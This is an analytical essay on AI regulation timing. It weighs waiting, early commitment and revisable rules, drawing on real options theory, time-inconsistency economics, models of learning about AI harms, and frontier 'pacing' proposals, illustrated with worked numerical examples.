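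Other surveys give very different figures. In a 2025 poll of 500 chief executives for Dataiku, which sells AI software, 26% of those in Britain and 59% of those in France said that unclear or changing regulations had led them to delay an AI project, according to Data Centre Solutions' *UK CEOs push ahead with AI as European rivals struggle with regulation*. France had the EU's detailed AI Act and Britain had no AI statute, so the comparison does not suggest that the absence of a law causes the most delay. French executives may have delayed projects because they disliked the Act's demands or were unsure how it would apply.

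In a later survey reported by SecurityBrief UK, the British figure was 51%, up from 26% a year earlier. Yet 89% of the British chief executives were "extremely confident" in their AI strategy. According to JD Supra's *Emerging Tech, Escalating Risks*, most organisations in a client survey by another law firm, Womble Bond Dickinson, were continuing to adopt AI despite inconsistent rules.

The reported delays are weak evidence for the first view. Executives may have blamed the law for delays that had other causes, and nobody checked their answers against the companies' accounts. These executives mostly buy AI systems, so their delays need not slow down the companies that build them.

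Postponed laws offer a better test. When the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk AI, and when Colorado moved the start of its first AI act, companies learned that they might have more time. The first view predicts that they put off both their compliance work and any product whose value depended on the final rules. The second predicts that they put off only the compliance work. The third predicts that they kept at least their cheaper preparations going, to avoid being caught unprepared. Comparing their compliance budgets before and after each announcement would help show which they did.

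The survey in DLA Piper's *A 360° View* comes closer to this question than the others, though it collected predictions. It found that 70% of business leaders expected a race to secure investment and deploy products before new dates were set for the EU's AI Act. This fits the second view's prediction for products and resembles the rush by wind farms to start before their tax credit expired. However, the survey is undated, so the leaders may have had an earlier delay in mind. DLA Piper sells legal advice too. In the same survey, 76% said they were clear about how the Act applied to their business, which gives little reason to think that doubt about its contents was driving the race.

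Even a good record of compliance budgets would cover only half of what the second view claims. Testing that view would require comparing the same companies' spending on safety and on capabilities as the law became more or less certain. None of these experiments, share-price studies and surveys makes that comparison.

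## The view that governments should wait and keep their options open

A legislature that holds off on an AI law this year can pass one next year, when it knows more, but it may struggle to get rid of a bad law once it has passed one. Governments therefore hold an option much like a firm's option to invest later, and the option is worth more when laws are harder to reverse. Colorado repealed its first AI act about two years after the governor signed it. Congress moves more slowly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, reports that only 27 congressional bills became law in 2023.

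### What a legislature gains by learning first

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues leaving a wild valley alone. People can develop the valley later if it turns out to have little natural value, but they cannot restore it once they have developed it. The missing value became known as quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of postponing a decision when news will arrive in the meantime, minus the value of postponing when no news will arrive.

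Suppose a legislature is considering a strict AI law that it could never repeal. If AI turns out to be dangerous, the law will bring a net benefit of 60. If AI turns out to be safe, the law will cost 40 in lost benefits. The two outcomes are equally likely, and in a year the legislature will know which is true. Leaving interest aside, the value of postponing is:

With news: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 = 30

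Without news: 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10

The quasi-option value is the difference, 20. The legislature also gives up a year of protection by waiting, so it should pass the law immediately if that protection is worth more than 20 on average. And if the year would bring no useful news, it has nothing to gain by waiting. (The firm's value of waiting in the first worked example, 12.7, was a net figure, because it already subtracted what the firm would earn by investing at once.)

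### When the harm cannot be undone

In Arrow and Fisher's example, developing the valley was irreversible, but protecting it was not. The same reasoning can favour early restrictions on AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) cannot recall the copies, but a legislature might be able to lift a temporary ban on publishing them.

With the same figures, releasing the model produces a gain of 40 if it is safe and a loss of 60 if it is dangerous. A legislature that bans release for a year and then allows it only if the model is safe can expect 0.5 × 40 = 20. If it learned nothing during the year, it would keep the ban and gain nothing. The quasi-option value is again 20, but now it favours acting early, because the release is permanent and the law is not. If both are permanent, the information comes too late to use, and the legislature should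 choose the option with the higher expected value, which here is the law, by 10.

A temporary restriction can also have lasting costs. The OECD points out that policy costs may be irreversible, for example when firms have to buy equipment that serves only one purpose. The money an AI developer spends on audit records is a similar cost.

### The case for not passing AI bills

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, applies real options theory to AI bills. Rinehart thinks that when technology advances faster than the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise. On this argument, the value of a new regulation depends on its immediate costs and benefits and on how much freedom it leaves the government to act later.

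Rinehart also argues that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. The federal government has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and officials can already use consumer protection law and order product recalls. If existing law prevents much of the harm, a year without a new law does less damage. But the number of documents does not show how well they cover any particular danger, and laws that punish a company after an accident are a poor substitute for prevention if the harm is permanent. Rinehart answers that detection matters more than prevention for existential risks, and that the federal government, not the states, should handle speculative risks. But detection helps only if officials receive the information in time to act on it.

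Rinehart concedes that when regulators keep their options open, companies that use the technology face regulatory uncertainty. Meta, for example, probably supports a federal law on children's apps because it would reduce the company's legal risk. But Rinehart replies that badly written state laws, passed in a hurry to provide certainty, could leave everyone worse off.

That is a good reason to reject a bad bill, but uncertainty about the law can still cause harm. If it led developers to postpone testing that would have prevented harm worth 8, the legislature's gain of 20 from waiting would fall to 12, before subtracting the lost year of protection. Existing law does not remove the uncertainty either, since the managers in Lee and colleagues' experiment seemed unsure how it applies to AI. Rinehart's argument is also weaker for state laws, his main target, if states can repeal them as quickly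 as Colorado did.

In the Harvard Kennedy School working paper *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) use the same theory but reach a more cautious conclusion. They treat AI regulation as an investment that comes with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. They think governments should monitor how well a rule works and be willing to reopen it when new evidence appears. But because AI might cause near-existential harm, they also think policymakers should "err on the side of caution". Three of their four options are available only after a government has made a rule, since it must have one to expand, revise or abandon.

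### Preparing while waiting

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to spend heavily on preparing for it. They call this "radical optionality". It rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, possibly within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to manage them.
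- A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight.
- Governments will take years to build the institutions they need for that oversight.

The fourth assumption separates the proposal from doing nothing. The law in the earlier example brings a benefit of 60 if AI is dangerous. If each year of delay after the danger becomes clear reduces that benefit by 20, a government that needs two years to hire experts and write rules will gain only 20 in the dangerous case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 20 = 10, compared with 0.5 × 60 = 30 if the government has prepared and can act immediately. Preparation is therefore worth up to 20, even though there is a 50% chance that the government will never need it.

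Winter and Bullock would first have developers publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details to the government in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule of this kind, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock would add independent audits later. They would also protect employees who report serious dangers, whereas California's SB 53 protects only certain employees whose work involves catastrophic risks.

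They also want governments to hire more technical experts than they currently need. Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, but they consider even that far too little. They suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They also want better security at AI companies, because a government cannot delay the release of a dangerous model once a foreign power has stolen it.

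The legal powers would be flexible. Some rules would take effect only if a specified event occurred, and regulators could update technical definitions without a new statute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, shows why the power to update definitions matters. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required a new law. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The company had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind it.

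Winter and Bullock apply the same reasoning to federal preemption. They opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate removed from a budget bill in 2025 by a vote of 99 to 1. They thought Congress would probably not have reversed the moratorium or soon passed a federal law to fill the gap. They would prefer one federal standard, but until Congress agrees on it they would keep state transparency laws, which are the kind of law Rinehart wants legislators to put off.

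They argue that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on these measures. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of being useless, they think the remaining 5% chance of helping would justify its cost many times over. This argument assumes that AI may soon transform society. It also does little to help a government decide which measures to fund first, since almost any plausible measure would qualify.

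Some people worry that an agency with new powers will use them too soon. Winter and Bullock take this seriously and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They left broader emergency powers out of their proposal because a government could abuse them. Bullock (2026) adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may be better off with a government that can regulate competently.

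The proposal does less to reduce uncertainty for firms. The government learns more about AI from developers' reports, but developers still do not know what it will require next. Bullock admits that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to need regulation. Developers could plan more easily if the government decided in advance what would trigger new rules.

### Learning as time passes

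The value of waiting depends on how governments learn about AI's dangers. Economists have built three models of AI regulation that differ on this point and lead to different conclusions.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) concludes that society should adopt a powerful new technology slowly if some of its harm may be irreversible. In the paper's model, each sector of the economy can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. But the new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely it thinks one is.

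In the simplest case, a sector should switch when:

N − O > p × s × [O / (r − g) + (D − 1) × N / (r − h)]

N is the sector's yearly output with the new technology and O is its yearly output with the old one, so the left side is the immediate gain from switching. The right side is the expected loss. p is the yearly chance of a disaster, and s is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. D is the damage as a multiple of the sector's output, r is the discount rate, and g and h are the growth rates of the old and new technologies. The part in brackets adds up the output the sector would have had with the old technology and the damage beyond what it produces with the new one.

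In an example from their 2023 working paper, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance that the technology is disastrous at 20%. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Their formulas give these results for two growth rates of the new one:

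| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is disastrous | Sectors that should use it (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should use it (3.8% growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, fewer sectors should be using a faster-growing technology after 40 years than a slower-growing one, even though the faster-growing one is more productive. This is partly because they assume that more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less.

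These results depend on the assumption that society learns at the same speed however widely the technology is used. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning or increase the risk. The 40 to 60 years should therefore not be read as a forecast for AI.

The model also gives little support for delaying regulation. In it, firms adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, so the government has to delay adoption. One way is to ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this can be better than no regulation. In their model, delaying the technology keeps society's options open, and the government may need to regulate early to delay it.

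### Learning only from use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) assumes the opposite, that society discovers harm only by using AI and so learns nothing from a delay. In the model, a planner chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of possible uses that the planner allows.

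Suppose full use of AI brings benefits of 10 in each period, but also causes damage of 30 if AI is harmful. At a 35% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period, since 10 − 0.35 × 30 = −0.5. Full use will reveal whether AI is harmful. There is a 65% chance that it is not, in which case the planner can continue and gain 10 in the second period. The expected gain over both periods is 6, so the planner should allow full use despite the expected loss in the first. This result holds only if the planner can stop AI use when it proves harmful. The table gives the best level of use in the first period under the assumptions in the January 2024 draft by Gans, ignoring interest.

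| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, which the planner can stop | Learning from use, which the planner cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the planner cannot stop AI use, the possibility of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a mildly pessimistic one bolder. Both should allow partial use, which may reveal the harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent. In the opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans similarly recommends small experiments instead of a pause in AI development.

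Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. Gans points out that laboratory tests work less well when the effects of AI depend on how people respond to it. For example, a test might not reveal whether students who use chatbots lose motivation. But before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it helps with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The case for learning through wide release is much weaker for those dangers, which are the main ones the frontier laws address. Gans mainly considers harms such as misinformation and job losses, not catastrophes.

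### Trial release before approval

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a compromise between waiting and full release. If the risk is low enough, the regulator allows a developer to release its system to everyone. Otherwise the regulator limits the release to a trial group, then uses the trial's results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the system. A larger trial is more likely to produce useful information but exposes more people to harm.

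The regulator could instead tax developers for the harm they cause, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when developers are too optimistic. Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 million, the full benefit to its users, and might do $100 million of damage to others. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 20% and the developer at 5%. If the developer has to pay for any damage, it expects to pay $5 million and releases the system, although the regulator expects damage of $20 million. The regulator could charge a tax in advance based on its own estimate, but to get the size of the trial right it would also need to know how optimistic the developer is. It wouldn't need to know this if it limited the number of users directly.

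The two-stage policy assumes that the developer can reverse a release after the trial, as Guerreiro and colleagues state in the 2025 version of their paper. They assume that a system does no further harm once the developer has withdrawn it. In the 2026 version, they conclude that if release is irreversible, the regulator should allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. A trial therefore suits a model that a company runs on its own computers better than one whose weights anyone can download.

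Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a real example of a trial release. Anthropic chose to do this itself, so the project is evidence that developers sometimes limit a release to learn about its risks. It does not show that a regulator would know how large a trial should be or have the staff to judge the results. A regulator would also need the legal power to require trials and withdraw systems, and it would have to get that power before it knew how dangerous the systems were.

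In the model, the developer has already designed its system when the regulator sets the rules, and the regulator makes no promise about whether it will approve the system later. The model therefore leaves out how fear of a refusal might have changed the developer's earlier decisions. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. Firms may have been reacting to the prospect of higher costs as well as to the uncertainty, but a regulator that counts only what it learns by waiting will miss any such decline.

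## The view that governments should commit early

A government that stays free to change a safety rule can also waive or postpone it, and firms that expect this have little reason to prepare. People who want governments to commit early add that some safety work takes so long that developers must begin before anyone knows how dangerous the next models will be.

### Good plans that governments abandon

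A policy that is best to announce may no longer be best to carry out once people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the classic account is Kydland and Prescott (1977), *Rules Rather than Discretion*. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains the idea with the example of a river that seldom floods. A government might announce that it will never compensate flood victims, to discourage people from building on the banks. But once a flood has destroyed homes there, helping the victims is the better policy. People know from past floods that the government will help, so they ignore the announcement and build anyway.

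Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon see fewer inventions. Kydland and Prescott argued that a government can choose the best policy for each situation as it arises and still do badly, because people's earlier decisions depended on what they expected it to do. The government need not be greedy or incompetent for this to happen. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

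### Enforcing a rule on firms that are not ready

Suppose a law will require each of a hundred firms to have a safety programme by a certain date. The programme costs a firm $30 million, and a firm without one pays a penalty of $50 million if officials enforce the law. Enforcement prevents $25 billion of harm. It costs society $5 billion if the industry is prepared but $40 billion if it is not, because officials would have to withdraw products that people depend on.

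| | Officials enforce the law | Officials relent |
|---|---|---|
| Industry is prepared | Each firm loses $30 million; society gains $20 billion | Each firm loses $30 million; society gains nothing |
| Industry is unprepared | Each firm loses $50 million; society loses $15 billion | Firms lose nothing; society gains nothing |

(The figures for society leave out the $3 billion that a hundred firms would spend on their programmes, which is too little to change the best outcome.)

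When the date arrives, officials who want the best result for society will enforce the law if the industry has prepared and relent if it hasn't. A firm that expects the others to prepare therefore expects enforcement, and spends $30 million to avoid losing $50 million. If it expects them not to prepare, it expects officials to relent and saves its money. Either expectation comes true if all the firms share it, so the same law can produce a safe industry or an unsafe one.

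If officials could bind themselves to enforce the law whatever happened, each firm would compare $30 million with $50 million and prepare, without having to guess what the others would do. Society would avoid the $15 billion loss because no firm would take the risk that leads to it.

The promise does not have to be fully credible. A firm will prepare if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 60%, since 60% of the $50 million penalty equals the $30 million cost of preparing. But the penalty has to be larger than that cost, so the small fines in the Illinois Act would not persuade any firm in this example, even if enforcement were certain.

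The safe outcome is harder to reach without a promise when the industry has few firms. A company that made up the whole industry could force officials to relent by failing to prepare. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, and one whose models many businesses depend on might expect officials to relent if it didn't prepare. Firms also have some reason to expect leniency, since Colorado postponed its first AI act and the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

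### How inventors respond to a government that can change its mind

Firms that develop safety technology for others to buy face a related risk. *Pollution permits and environmental innovation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1996) studies an inventor who might develop a device that eliminates pollution. The inventor can patent the device, but the government also sells permits to pollute, and a factory needs only the device or a permit.

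Suppose the research costs $30 million and a permit costs $1 million. If each of a hundred factories would pay $1 million for the device instead, the inventor could collect $100 million. Once the device exists, however, the government can cut the price of a permit to $100,000. The inventor then has to charge slightly less than that and collects under $10 million. The factories get clean technology cheaply and nobody pollutes, so the price cut is good policy at that point. But an inventor who foresees it will not do the research. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the government cuts the price to zero and research stops, despite the patent.

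A company that sells testing or monitoring tools to AI developers could lose its market in a similar way. If legislators let developers assess their own models instead, the company would have to compete with an option that costs almost nothing.

A government could promise in advance to issue a fixed number of permits. The inventor would then do some research, but factories would still use the permits, so the device would not reduce pollution. Laffont and Tirole preferred to give factories an option to pollute at a price set beforehand. A factory would then buy the device whenever it was cheaper than that price, which would reward the inventor and cut pollution.

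A government's freedom to change its rules does not always reduce investment. A companion paper, *Pollution Permits and Compliance Strategies* (Laffont and Tirole, 1994), looks at factories that invest in cleaning up their own pollution. The government charges more for permits than the pollution costs society, because it wants the revenue. Factories expect the high price and overinvest in cleanup to avoid paying it, so a promise of cheaper permits would help. The effect depends on what the government will be tempted to do later. With AI safety rules, the stronger temptation is probably to relax them for firms that are not ready, which would lead to too little investment.

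Legislators sometimes refuse to make binding promises. The 1990 American law that created sulphur permits allowed the government to limit, revoke or modify them, apparently to keep its flexibility. The EPA's 2005 sulphur rule would have halved the value of later permits in the eastern states.

Later research suggests that inventors can sometimes cope without a government commitment. *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment* (2016) reaches one result close to Laffont and Tirole's, but its conclusions are much less pessimistic than those of earlier work in which inventors could not collect the returns on their research.

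### Safety work that has to come first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". His argument is about preparation time, and it applies even if firms fully trust the government.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan works out what the argument for early commitment requires by modeling a developer that divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. In the model, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI system less dangerous.

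The regulator in the model promises a monthly ceiling on the risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. It also promises that no stage of progress will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up. It has to fix its rule before it knows how productive safety research is.

At full speed, development takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The ceiling allows a combined risk of about 4.8% a month for three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so researchers would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If a developer put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them would take at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, the usual 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

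That may not be enough time, because the developer also has to build the models and safety research may be less productive than expected. If safety research is *a* times as productive as Gan's central assumption, the minimum time is 17.2/*a* months. If *a* is below 0.57, the minimum exceeds 30 months and no rule can satisfy both promises.

Gan shows that a policy called "learn-then-replay" comes close to this limit. For the first 12 months, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance its models. Computing power doubles every six months, so by then the developer has four times as much. It can then follow its original development schedule a year late, using one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the rest on safety. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over.

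This version of the policy works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central assumption. At that lower bound, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two. If the regulator can rule out lower productivity, the developer can do less safety work and serve customers sooner.

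| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for | Minimum time for all-out safety work | Can a rule keep both promises? | Five-year service value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 17 months | Yes | 4.1% |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes | 13% |
| 0.60 | 29 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| 0.50 | 34 months | No | None applies |

The scenario favours early commitment because the danger arrives late and suddenly. At full speed, the risk passes the ceiling after about 13 months, and three quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months. A legislature that waited for clear signs of danger before drafting a rule could easily be too late. But Gan does not directly compare early and late legislation, and the table also shows that better evidence about safety research would be valuable, because it would let a regulator identify which promises it could keep and would reduce their cost to customers.

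The main inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than estimates from data. They include the 75% risk, the 18 months and the year that a rival would need. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of only 5% to 10%, though for less specific scenarios. A lower overall risk would not change the productivity limits in the table if the regulator tightened the ceiling in proportion.

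The case for starting early also depends on whether safety knowledge carries over to stronger models. If half of it became useless as models improved, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than Gan's central case assumes. If stronger models also tripled the productivity of safety research, then, ignoring the monthly ceiling, the best time for a 12-month pause would move from the start to about month nine. Gan's model also assumes that developers obey the rule, so it leaves out the problem in the enforcement example.

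### What supporters of early commitment want

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a proposed federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but rejected a general stop or pause. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's release or further training, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Developers could not pass set capability levels without matching improvements in safety.

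The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. The aim is to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can check the results. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report Amodei's argument that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits, under which companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold.

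Anthropic's conduct shows why a company might want its rivals bound too. It adopted a wait of only 14 days, which *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes partly to pressure from competitors and investors. It also delayed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

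Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers it hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he imagines AI going through six more generations after self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

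Even if Congress passed Amodei's plan, developers would still face some uncertainty. Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both positions. They may be good for safety, but developers would know only the minimum required of them.

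### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Sacks argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use. A compliance programme that costs $100 million a year would take 1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 20% if it were $500 million.

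Limiting the law to frontier companies addresses part of this objection, because a business that adapts a small model would be exempt, but it does not help a start-up that is about to reach the frontier. The exemption also has a drawback because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, worry about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

It is less clear that the waiting period would protect a leading company, because the company with the best model has the most to lose from not using it for research, and a competitor further behind might not have to wait at all. Sacks's objection applies better to the audits, especially if the process is hard to understand, as Rogers found with medical devices.

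Some critics who favour regulation also distrust the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Fortune replied to Sacks that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This does not settle the matter, because an industry can thrive while its rules keep new companies out. A better test would be whether the law's costs rise with the risk of a company's models or are much the same for every company it covers.

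Sacks would rather let companies innovate without asking permission and deal with particular risks in a "targeted way", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). This approach avoids the fixed costs, but it gives developers no early indication of which safety work the government will eventually require.

### Committing to the wrong rule

Economists have mostly found that a government with perfect information does at least as well by committing as by deciding later, but a government writing AI rules has nothing close to perfect information. In the example of the hundred firms, if the required programme turned out to be useless, society would lose the $5 billion cost of enforcement and the $3 billion the firms had spent. If the programme worked, society would gain $17 billion after the firms' costs. Committing would be better than having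 no law only if the government had more than a 32% chance of choosing a useful programme.

A rule could be worse than useless. Gan tested a rule that makes developers do capability research with older models, which resembles Amodei's waiting period but is much longer, at 21 months. When safety research achieved nothing, the rule raised the risk of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because developers spent more time operating dangerous models. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the rule's effect ranged from a 12-point increase in risk to a 36-point reduction. A pause that moved computing power from capability research into safety research reduced the risk under all ten, by 21 to 68 points. These results suggest that the effect of a wait depends a good deal on what developers do with the time, though they do not show that a wait of 60 to 90 days would be harmful.

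Early legislation may not make the rules clear. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. Clearer rules can also provide less protection, as the simulation of the mercury standard showed.

### Promises that a later legislature can break

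In an article on Kydland, the economist David Henderson describes the US Constitution, enforced by independent courts, as one way to make a government's promises believable. An AI law would be an ordinary statute, so a later Congress could repeal it. If the chance of repeal were 10% each year, the law would have a 59% chance of lasting five years, just below the 60% at which the firms in the enforcement example prepare. The government could raise the penalty, but firms might doubt that officials would impose a very large one.

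The worst result occurs when the government keeps a promise that firms did not believe. The firms do not prepare, officials enforce the law anyway, and society loses $15 billion.

A government can also break its promise without repealing a rule. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require a federal agency to evaluate frontier models before release. The agency could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would have real force only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up. A later government could therefore weaken the rule by cutting the agency's budget, which attracts less attention than repeal.

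Still, the government may not need to keep persuading firms forever. If the cost of enforcement in the example falls steadily as more firms prepare, officials will want to enforce the law once 43 of the hundred are ready, which gives the other firms reason to believe they will. The promise is most at risk before the law takes effect, which is when Colorado repealed its first AI act. AI developers also have to repeat much of their testing for each new model, so a government might have to persuade them more than once.

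## When committing, waiting or a revisable rule works best

Whether a government should commit or wait depends mainly on how much it would learn by waiting, how much damage a wrong rule would do, how much firms put off safety investment while the law is in doubt, and whether AI could do permanent harm in the meantime. A government can also adopt a revisable rule, which binds firms now but which it can change later through a procedure or trigger fixed in advance.

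### Three choices compared

Suppose a government has drafted a safety rule that has a 40% chance of being wrong. If it commits to the rule and the rule is wrong, society loses 50, so the expected loss from committing is 20. If it waits, it learns which rule is right and avoids the error, but firms put off safety work until the law is settled, so society loses an amount D.

Under a revisable rule, the government can correct a mistake after society has lost only 15, so the expected loss is 6. But firms doubt that the rule will last, so they put off some of their safety work, which adds 0.4D to the loss.

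| Cost of delayed safety work (D) | Loss from waiting | Loss from a revisable rule | Loss from a firm commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 | 26 | 20 |

Waiting is best if D is below 10, the revisable rule if D is between 10 and 35, and a firm commitment if D is above 35.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured D for AI. D could be negative if firms do more under the threat of a rule than under a settled one, as some coal plants did in the simulation of the mercury standard. D also leaves out capability investment. If uncertainty delayed new models too, the government would have to count the loss to customers and any gain in safety.

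### How the answer moves

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Waiting is best | Revisable rule is best | Firm commitment is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | D below 10 | D from 10 to 35 | D above 35 |
| The rule has a 20% chance of being wrong | D below 5 | D from 5 to 17.5 | D above 17.5 |
| A wrong rule does a tenth of the damage | D below 1 | D from 1 to 3.5 | D above 3.5 |
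| Firms' doubt about a revisable rule costs 0.7D | D below 20 | Never | D above 20 |
| Waiting only halves the chance of error | Never | D below 35 | D above 35 |
| Waiting also risks permanent harm, with an expected cost of 8 | Never | D below 35 | D above 35 |

A revisable rule is useful only if firms trust it enough to start work. If their doubt costs 0.7D or more, the government should either commit or wait.

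Waiting might only halve the chance of error if officials learn mostly by applying a rule, much as society learns about AI by using it in Gans's model. If the government learned nothing either way, it would eventually face a 40% chance of error whatever it did. A firm commitment would then be best if doubt delayed even a little useful safety work.

How much harm a wrong rule does depends on what it requires. A requirement to publish a safety framework does little harm if it turns out to be pointless, but a mistaken ban on training certain models could do a great deal. A government might therefore commit firmly to the publication requirement and delay a decision on the ban.

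### Fixing some parts and leaving others open

A law can state in advance that extra duties begin once a model shows a particular capability, such as helping a beginner make a weapon. Developers then know what they will have to do, and legislators do not have to predict when a dangerous model will arrive. The Illinois Act partly does this by requiring developers to publish thresholds, but each developer chooses its own and could set them too high. Even if the law set the thresholds, a developer could delay the tests or run them with too little effort to reveal what a model can do. Triggers based on cost are easier to check but go out of date, as DeepSeek's cheap model showed soon after the veto of California's SB 1047.

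Another design is the carbon-price floor used in climate policy. The government sets a minimum price for emitting carbon dioxide but lets the price rise above it. Investors in clean technology still don't know how much they will earn, but they know more about the worst case, which matters most under Bernanke's bad news principle. If the developer in the earlier examples had been guaranteed that its audit programme would be worth at least slightly more than 95, it would have started without waiting, even though the programme cost 100. For AI, the floor could be a short list of tests. Later rules could add tests to the list but not remove any.

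A floor is reliable only if the government keeps to it. Britain introduced a carbon price floor for power stations in 2013 and planned to raise it from about £16 a tonne to £30 by 2020. In 2014 the government decided that the tax supporting the floor would not rise above £18. A floor under AI testing would also keep in place any test that turned out to be useless.

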